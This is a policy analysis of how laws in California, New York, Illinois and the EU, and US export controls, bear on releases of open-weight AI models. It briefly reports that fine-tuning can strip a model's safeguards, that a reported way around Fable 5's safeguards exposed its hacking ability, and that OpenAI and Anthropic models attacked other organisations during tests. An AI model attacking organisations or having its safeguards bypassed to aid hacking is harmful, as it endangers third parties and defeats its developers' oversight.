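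Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty. The developer had to consider what derivatives might do, but it cannot know who will download the weights or what they will train the model to do. That training may also remove the developer's safeguards.

Liability then gives developers a financial reason to be cautious. A closed developer can cite its policing of the service after launch as evidence of reasonable care. A developer that publishes weights lacks that evidence, usually earns nothing from the download, and could still be sued over the decision to publish. Even a company that believed its model was safe would have reason to keep the weights private or stay below the threshold. Universities and small firms would then lose models to build on, although the bill did not regulate them directly.

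### The amendments and the veto

The legislature amended the bill repeatedly during this dispute, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone. The final version resolved the shutdown objection almost completely by limiting the shutdown duty to training and to copies "controlled by" the developer. A developer did not have to be able to switch off weights that a stranger had downloaded.

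The bill would still have let the state restrict some uses of copies outside the developer's control. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The requirement applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, a rate at which 10^26 operations would take about 11.6 days. An operator could therefore have stopped someone from retraining published weights on a very large scale, but could not have stopped a hospital or a criminal from running the model on a few private servers.

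The amendments on fine-tuning added the $10 million condition, which protected small companies from accidentally becoming developers of a covered model. The legislature also reduced the role of the proposed regulator. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a version from March that established a state body to oversee the development of these models. The final bill had a nine-member board to approve regulations and guidance, with one seat for the open-source community.

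Supporters also had a fair answer on liability, since the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee that nobody would misuse the model. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed. These exclusions bring the bill close to the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues.

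One part of the objection still held. If a model could give serious help with a biological weapon and only its refusals prevented this, a closed developer could add filters on its own servers and argue that it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. A developer that published the weights could not have relied on filters or refusals. To publish lawfully, it would have had to remove the dangerous knowledge or build safeguards that survived further training. SB 1047 could well have kept such a model's weights private, and supporters could fairly regard that as the bill's purpose.

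The prediction was much weaker for less dangerous models. Their developers would have had to pay for tests, records and audits, but could still have published the models. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while the legislature was still amending the bill. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, which is below the bill's threshold of 10^26, so its release is not evidence of how Meta would have behaved under the bill.

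In his veto message, Newsom objected to selecting models by their size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 1047 never took effect, so the claim that it would have stopped open releases was never tested.

### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. It has been in force since January 2026.

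GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which omits SB 1047's bar on risky releases, its shutdown duty and its rules for derivatives. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. It drops the cost condition and instead places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates.

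Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card, the document that developers often publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information.

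SB 53's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for "modification" and "copying", so it covers publishing weights. A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to produce the same report as a developer selling access to a closed one. The law also requires large developers to describe how they protect weights from theft, but this applies only to "unreleased" weights, so publishing weights does not conflict with the requirement.

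SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about dangerous information that people can already get. SB 1047 excluded only covered models and their derivatives as alternative sources, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller open-weight model that gave the same information. SB 53 excludes all general-purpose AI models. A developer cannot justify leaving a risk out of its assessment by pointing to a rival's published model that gives the same answers. This prevents each release from expanding what counts as already available for the next.

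The law could still delay a release indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If the company commits in its framework to certain tests before publishing any weights, skipping them can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The company can change this commitment if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue over $500 million, so damage to its reputation may be the stronger deterrent. Smaller developers must also publish the transparency report, but the law's fines apply only to large ones.

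New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act applied only to models with computing costs above $100 million, but the amendment matched its coverage to that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

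New York's law also sets a condition that California lacks. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's name, main owners, offices and contacts. It contains no test results, and the company can file it long before a model is ready, so it should not delay a planned release.

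Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The version that the state senate passed uses the same thresholds as California and New York and requires a similar filing from 2027 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), though a draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030 (Assembly committee analysis, *SB 53*).

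The Illinois audit examines whether the developer complied during the year. A developer does not need a favourable audit before each release, but a critical one could make it more careful with its next release.

California returned to audits in September 2026 with SB 813. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that a state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law states that nobody has to use one to develop or deploy a model. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may consider an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit does not decide the case. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to want such evidence, because they can do little about misuse after release. SB 813 could delay a release if a company chose to wait for an auditor's report.

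| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Condition before release | Separate rule for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 FLOP, costing over $100 million | None | Tests and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk; no state approval | None, but shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Transparency report by release day; no approval | None |
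| RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Same report; large developers also file a statement and pay a fee; no approval | None |
| SB 315, as the Illinois Senate passed it | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Same report; large developers also file a statement and pay a fee; no approval | None |
| SB 813 | None | None | None; verification is voluntary | None |

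### Which open-weight developers the laws reach

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to very few open-weight models, if any. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese models with the most training compute reach only about a fifth of the laws' compute threshold. Alibaba and Tencent earn far more than $500 million a year, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold.

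Repeated post-training could eventually take a model over the computing threshold, because the laws add a developer's later training to the original run. For example, the computing used for GLM-5.3's post-training is added to that used for its base model. But a developer starting at a fifth of the threshold would have to add four times the computing it had already used to reach it.

Large American companies can be frontier developers because of their closed models and still publish open-weight models that need no transparency report. Google's Gemma 4 31B is an example. Even if all 31 billion parameters are active, its training would pass 10^26 FLOP only after about 540 trillion tokens, some 15 times the number implied for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. A small model distilled from a very large one would probably also fall outside the definition of a frontier model, which does not mention the computing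 that went into a larger model whose answers served as training data. Amazon easily meets the revenue test, so whether its open-weight model Ergo needs the full report depends only on how much computing went into it.

The laws are also unlikely to affect small companies that adapt open-weight models. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more computing power than the threshold. A firm that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power does not take on the original developer's duties. This removes much of the uncertainty about altered copies that troubled critics of SB 1047.

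### Predicted delays and actual releases

Of the three laws with a compute threshold, only SB 53 was in force during 2026, and it can't explain Z.ai's decision in August to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The model was almost certainly below the threshold, in which case the company did not have to file a report with California. Even if a report had been required, Z.ai could have published it and the weights on the same day. Z.ai's stated reason, the model's hacking ability, explains the delay much better. Ding and Anderson connect Chinese developers' later caution to their government's export proposal.

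The New York and Illinois laws could have influenced releases in 2026 only if companies were preparing for them in advance. A developer might eventually try to avoid them by writing a licence that excludes those states, since the RAISE Act covers models deployed even partly in New York. For a company that also sells access to its models, that would cost far more than filing a form and publishing a report. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

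SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that set the law's thresholds. If the legislature lowered the compute threshold to the European Union's 10^25 FLOP, SB 53 would cover the largest Chinese models.

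## The European Union's AI Act and its computing threshold

The European Union already applies the lower threshold that California could adopt. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates many uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sets out how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and explains the main points in its *General FAQ*. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

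The duties fall on a model's provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the European market under its own name, wherever it is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, through a programming interface, an app or a download. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that this includes supplying a model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. A company that uploads weights to Hugging Face and charges nothing can therefore be a provider. Hugging Face does not become one by hosting the file, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

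### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. For an open-weight model, a designation could easily come after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

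A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice will often be due before the model is finished. The developer does not need permission and can carry on without a reply.

In the notice, the developer may argue that its model does not belong in the category, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. Developers of open-weight models could make this argument more often than others, since their models usually trail the most advanced closed models by several months. But if the Commission exempted models for trailing by a few months, hardly any open-weight model would face the heavier duties, however much computing power its training used.

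The counting rules also matter near the threshold. According to the overview from artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer whose true total was 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could report anything from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 and stay within that margin.

The total includes post-training and the computing used to generate synthetic training text, even text that the developer later discards. It excludes failed experiments, evaluations and synthetic text that is already public. For example, using a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model would take about two operations per parameter for each token. This would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the smaller model's total, a fifth of the threshold.

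### Where the open-source exemption ends

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and a separate guide for businesses that build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the amended law, shows that providers of open-source models do not have to write either. Foreign providers of open-source models also do not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

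To qualify for this exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it freely. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, limits the number of users, or requires payment for certain commercial uses. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence.

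No part of the exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that a model's transparency and open licence are not sufficient grounds for excusing it from the rules. This limit is sensible, because the exemption spares developers from documenting what anyone can already inspect, and being open to inspection does not make a dangerous model safer.

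The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and then assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Some of these duties are harder to meet for open weights. For example, a developer of open weights may learn of an incident only when the victim or the press reports it, while a closed developer can find out from its own records.

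### What the Code of Practice asks before release

Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a framework explaining how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. The company tests for these dangers, normally with help from outside evaluators, and releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable by its own criteria. It describes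 all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report is due by the day of release, though a company acting in good faith can submit an interim version and send the full one up to 15 working days later.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the wait depends mostly on the company's own testing. Finding an outside evaluator could take weeks if the company starts looking only when the model is finished.

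The Code does not ban publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model, but it calls for safeguards that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. As under California's vetoed bill, a developer that relies on its model's refusals would struggle to meet this standard if the model could give serious help with a weapon. The Code suggests measures such as withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually, much as Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023.

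The Code's security measures, which protect weights from theft, apply only until the developer publishes the weights. They also do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A developer planning to publish must therefore guard the weights during training and testing. Keeping a finished model secure costs money, so the developer has a small financial reason to publish sooner.

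### Retraining someone else's model

A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't determine or estimate that figure, the cutoff under the guidelines is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, it also takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

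Few companies will reach this level. A third of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model with 104 billion active parameters, this means further training on about 10.7 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' longest retraining runs used 300 million tokens. On such a model, those runs would take about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of the amount at which a company counts as a new provider.

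The rule protects small firms that adapt published models, but it also means that someone who removes a model's refusals and shares the result does not take on a provider's duties. The original developer has to anticipate such changes in its assessment.

### Which open-weight models pass the threshold

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the European threshold of computing power when it came out in 2024, before the rules applied. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models used about twice the threshold. The formula 6ND indicates how much training text would put other models over it. The table takes the numbers of active parameters and the scores on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The table's figure for Mistral Large 4 assumes 52 billion active parameters,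 and the model's index score is for the preview version.

| Model | Active parameters, billion | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, trillion | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 | 32 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 49 | 34 | 36 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 | 40 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 | 93 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 | 104 | 39 |

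If each model had been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B appears to have been, Kimi K3 would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, and Mistral Large 4 would be just over it. GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro would be just under, although both score higher than the first two. GLM-5.3-Flash would need far more text to reach the threshold, yet it also scores higher than the preview of Mistral Large 4. The threshold covers some of the strongest open-weight models, but whether a model exceeds it depends as much on the model's design as on its capabilities.

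Total parameters are an even poorer guide. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Act, equates 10^25 FLOP with roughly 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but Epoch AI's estimate of the April version's training compute is slightly below the threshold.

### Meta, Tencent and licences that leave out Europe

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Europe was on the wrong path and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act. A company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and will probably face closer scrutiny, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If Meta publishes another model above the threshold, complying could therefore take Meta longer than if it had signed. Meta's later turn to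 closed models affected users everywhere, so the Code does not obviously explain it.

Meta had already left Europeans out of some releases. In July 2024, it said it would not offer its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of unpredictable regulation. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, it withheld the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta kept the exclusion in April 2025 for Llama 4, where it applied to every model because all of them were multimodal.

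The computing threshold can't explain this. The smaller multimodal model in Llama 3.2 had only 11 billion parameters. Meta also let Europeans download Llama 3.1 405B, which took far more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the Act's rules for such models were not yet in force. The more likely cause was the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's privacy law. In June 2024, at the request of Ireland's privacy regulator, Meta had paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

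Tencent's motives are less clear. Its licence for Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, excluded only the EU, and licences for several later models also excluded the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent reported 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion training tokens for Hunyuan-Large, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the European threshold. The United Kingdom has no law like the AI Act. General caution about privacy, copyright and AI rules fits these exclusions better than the threshold does.

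Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company still builds the model into a product for sale there, the European company becomes the provider. A bank or software firm could then have to submit risk assessments to the Commission for a model it did not train, which gives businesses a strong reason to avoid the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. The AI Office offered to work closely with companies that had signed the Code so that their models could reach the market without delay. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order changes. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases, and that it is building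 its own secure facilities for testing advanced models.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with revenue below €500 million, so they can be fined more than 3 per cent of their revenue. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information.

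The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with it.

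Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name them and was still reviewing replies in October. Their inclusion shows that the Commission intends to apply the Act to developers outside Europe, but not that it considers any particular Chinese model to have systemic risk. The Act requires the missing summaries for all general-purpose models, including open-source ones trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

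The Commission's safety enforcement has so far concentrated on closed models. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission requested information from the two companies after their models attacked other organisations during tests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked both for more details. In November, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission followed up with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims about training compute, because the heaviest duties depend on figures developers supply themselves.

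### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, a French company that signed the Code, published the weights of a trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, after the Commission gained its new powers. It opened a preview of the model on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights "by the end of the month". It released them on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

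It is unclear whether the model has systemic risk. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that Mistral's documents don't show how the company classified it. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which makes a training total above 10^25 FLOP quite plausible. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, less than half its rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the cluster would perform 10^25 operations in about 30 days. Training runs for models of this size often last longer.

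Under the guidelines' criteria, Mistral would not qualify for the open-source exemption even if the model's training compute were below the threshold, so it has to write the full documentation either way. The model's licence allows companies to adapt it and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a paid licence.

During the 23 days, Mistral kept training the model and had security companies, selected partners and state authorities attack a less restricted version of it. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. According to Mistral, refusals of malicious hacking requests rose only from 95 to 97 per cent. Outsiders can't tell whether testing lengthened the period at all, because they don't know when the tests ended and Mistral would have wanted the extra training anyway.

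The AI Act is unlikely to explain the gap between the preview of Mistral Large 4 and the release of its weights. The preview had already placed the model on the European market, so any assessment required beforehand was due by 6 October. If the Act delayed the model, it delayed the preview, and Mistral did not miss any public date for that. The same reasoning applies to any developer that offers access through its own service before uploading the weights. Holding a model back entirely may not postpone the duties either, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally.

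Mistral also had good commercial reasons to publish on time. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was marketing the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Those customers need weights they can keep, and they could already get several Chinese models with higher overall scores.

### A European rule and a worldwide file

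The developer of a closed model controls who logs in, so it can open the service in one country months before another. But once a model's weights are available anywhere, Europeans can get copies too. A developer that wants to comply fully with the Act before serving Europe therefore has to delay the release everywhere or exclude the EU in its licence. Adding the exclusion takes one sentence and doesn't hold up the release, so companies that earn little in Europe are unlikely to choose a worldwide delay.

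Excluding the EU is a harder choice for companies with more business there. Huxiu reports that the German industrial group Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its engineering software, and that other European firms are moving to Chinese models because they are cheap and can run on a company's own machines. Excluding the EU would put these customers off and could shift the Act's duties onto them. Mistral can't realistically exclude its home market. For such companies, unfinished safety tests could delay the release of the weights worldwide.

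A developer can also publish without complying and risk a fine, though collecting it from a company with no staff or assets in Europe would be difficult. The Commission could order the company to withdraw the model from the European market, but this would mainly hurt sales of a hosted version. The Act's influence over a Chinese release therefore depends largely on how much European business the developer has or hopes to win.

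Release dates show no clear sign of a delay. On Raschka's measure, the lag of Moonshot's models was 95 days for Kimi K3, whose weights were due just before the Commission's powers took effect. It fell to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three months into enforcement. Progress at Moonshot could have hidden a delay of a week or two, and the company may have given little weight to the risk of a fine.

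The Act also gave developers a clear reason to release models before 2 August 2025. Models already on the European market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while later models had to comply from the start. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, three days after the cutoff, so either they were not ready sooner or the company did not think the two extra years were worth rushing for.

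## American export controls on model weights

Under the European rules, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough to publish. An export licence is government permission to transfer controlled technology abroad, and requiring one would let an official decide instead. The United States has considered requiring licences to publish open weights but has never done so. It has required them on paper for closed weights, and has used its export powers to take a closed model offline.

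### The 2023 order and the NTIA's advice

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found, but they didn't need permission to train or release anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order also commissioned a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, invited public comments in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and reported that July. The agency considered three approaches: restricting the weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

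Like Kapoor and colleagues, the agency judged open weights by their marginal risk, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even with perfect forecasts of what models could do. It therefore wanted the government to collect evidence first. The agency admitted it could say little about future models, and its fact sheet limited the advice to "currently available systems" (NTIA (2024)).

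Those systems are long out of date. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. By mid-year, Chinese models were handling roughly 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter. Tests by CAISI and AISI now provide some of the evidence the NTIA wanted, and they show that some open-weight models have serious hacking skills. This strengthens the case for a restriction, but an American one would now miss most of the models that matter, because Chinese companies publish them.

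### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations to the list of controlled technologies, as entry 4E091.

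Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. The bureau exempted companies based in the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, if they met security conditions. These companies could also have stored the weights in most other countries, but not in China. For recipients outside this group, officials would have refused applications by default. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. It did not cover access through an app or programming interface, because the bureau wanted foreigners to be able to use the models without holding the weights.

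The bureau's technical notes give the formula 6ND for counting operations. They also include a rule about synthetic data that is stricter than Europe's. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished text from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that text. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to count the operations spent training it. A small closed model distilled from a 10^26 model could therefore fall under the control, although California's law would probably not cover it.

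### Why published weights were exempt

American export rules generally do not apply to technology that anyone can freely obtain, and BIS followed that practice for model weights. It also gave reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", citing small research groups that study safety and small firms that build translation tools. It promised to keep monitoring the matter and cited the NTIA's report.

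An American company with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to give the weights to an Indian company, and would probably have been unable to get one. Under the exemption, the same company could have published the weights to the whole world, including China, without a licence. If the rule affected the timing of open releases at all, it slightly favoured publishing. It could have slowed only the preparations for a release, because giving foreign hosting firms an early copy would have meant exporting unpublished weights.

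The bureau also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one from the licence requirement, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. Under the entry, officials would take the most capable published model, work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable one with the most efficient published methods, and exempt any closed model trained with fewer.

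If matching the best open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would have become free to export. But Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Matching those models would probably take a similar amount if their developers published their methods, so the exclusion would not have freed any closed models. A closed model trained inefficiently with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have stayed under control even if Kimi K3 outperformed it, which contradicts the bureau's reasoning about theft.

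The bureau gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, it told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to rescind it formally, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rescission took another 18 months. National Law Review (2026) reports that a rule released on 16 November 2026, to take effect three days later, removed entry 4E091 and the related control on foreign-made weights, and added limits on rented computing for Chinese companies. Nobody had to apply for a licence under 4E091, so it can't have delayed a release.

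### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. An American company had reportedly told officials about a way around the model's safeguards that exposed its full hacking ability. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an individual licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or its sibling Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

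Lutnick did not use entry 4E091, which was still in the regulations at the time. That entry covered files, not access. He used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, as Just Security notes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in this one:

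- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick named that second danger in the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That danger explains a restriction on Chinese and Russian users better than one on Canadians or on Anthropic's own foreign employees.

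Using a hosted model also may not count as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights. Commerce could reply that access lets competitors copy the model by distillation. That argument would probably fail, according to the essay, because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the code from the program. In a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had skipped a required notice process. A customer with staff in Canada sued.

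The letter worked within hours, whatever its legal merits. Commerce then relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, Fable 5 returned to the public with extra safeguards. Both the quick shutdown and the staged return were possible because Anthropic ran every copy of the model. If Anthropic had published the weights that Tuesday, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived, and neither Anthropic nor Commerce could have added safeguards to those copies.

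The suspension also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights. According to National Law Review, President Macron of France warned at that month's G7 summit that an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies as well as economies that depend on them. Mistral later marketed Large 4 to businesses worried about such a cutoff. A control on closed models may therefore encourage open releases in other countries, though Mistral was publishing weights long before June 2026.

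### Whether a licence could cover publication

Commerce would have a stronger argument against a developer about to publish weights than it had against Anthropic. Someone who downloads weights receives the technology itself, so the doubt about remote access would not apply. Chinese and Russian military intelligence could also download the weights, which brings publication much closer to the danger that section 744.22 addresses.

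The main obstacle in the regulations to controlling open weights is section 734.7, which excludes published technology from export control. It clearly protects people who copy weights that are already public, but whether it protects the first upload is less clear. Weights on a company's private servers are not yet published, so Commerce could send a letter after the company announces an open release and before it uploads the files. The company could answer that the exclusion permits unrestricted posting.

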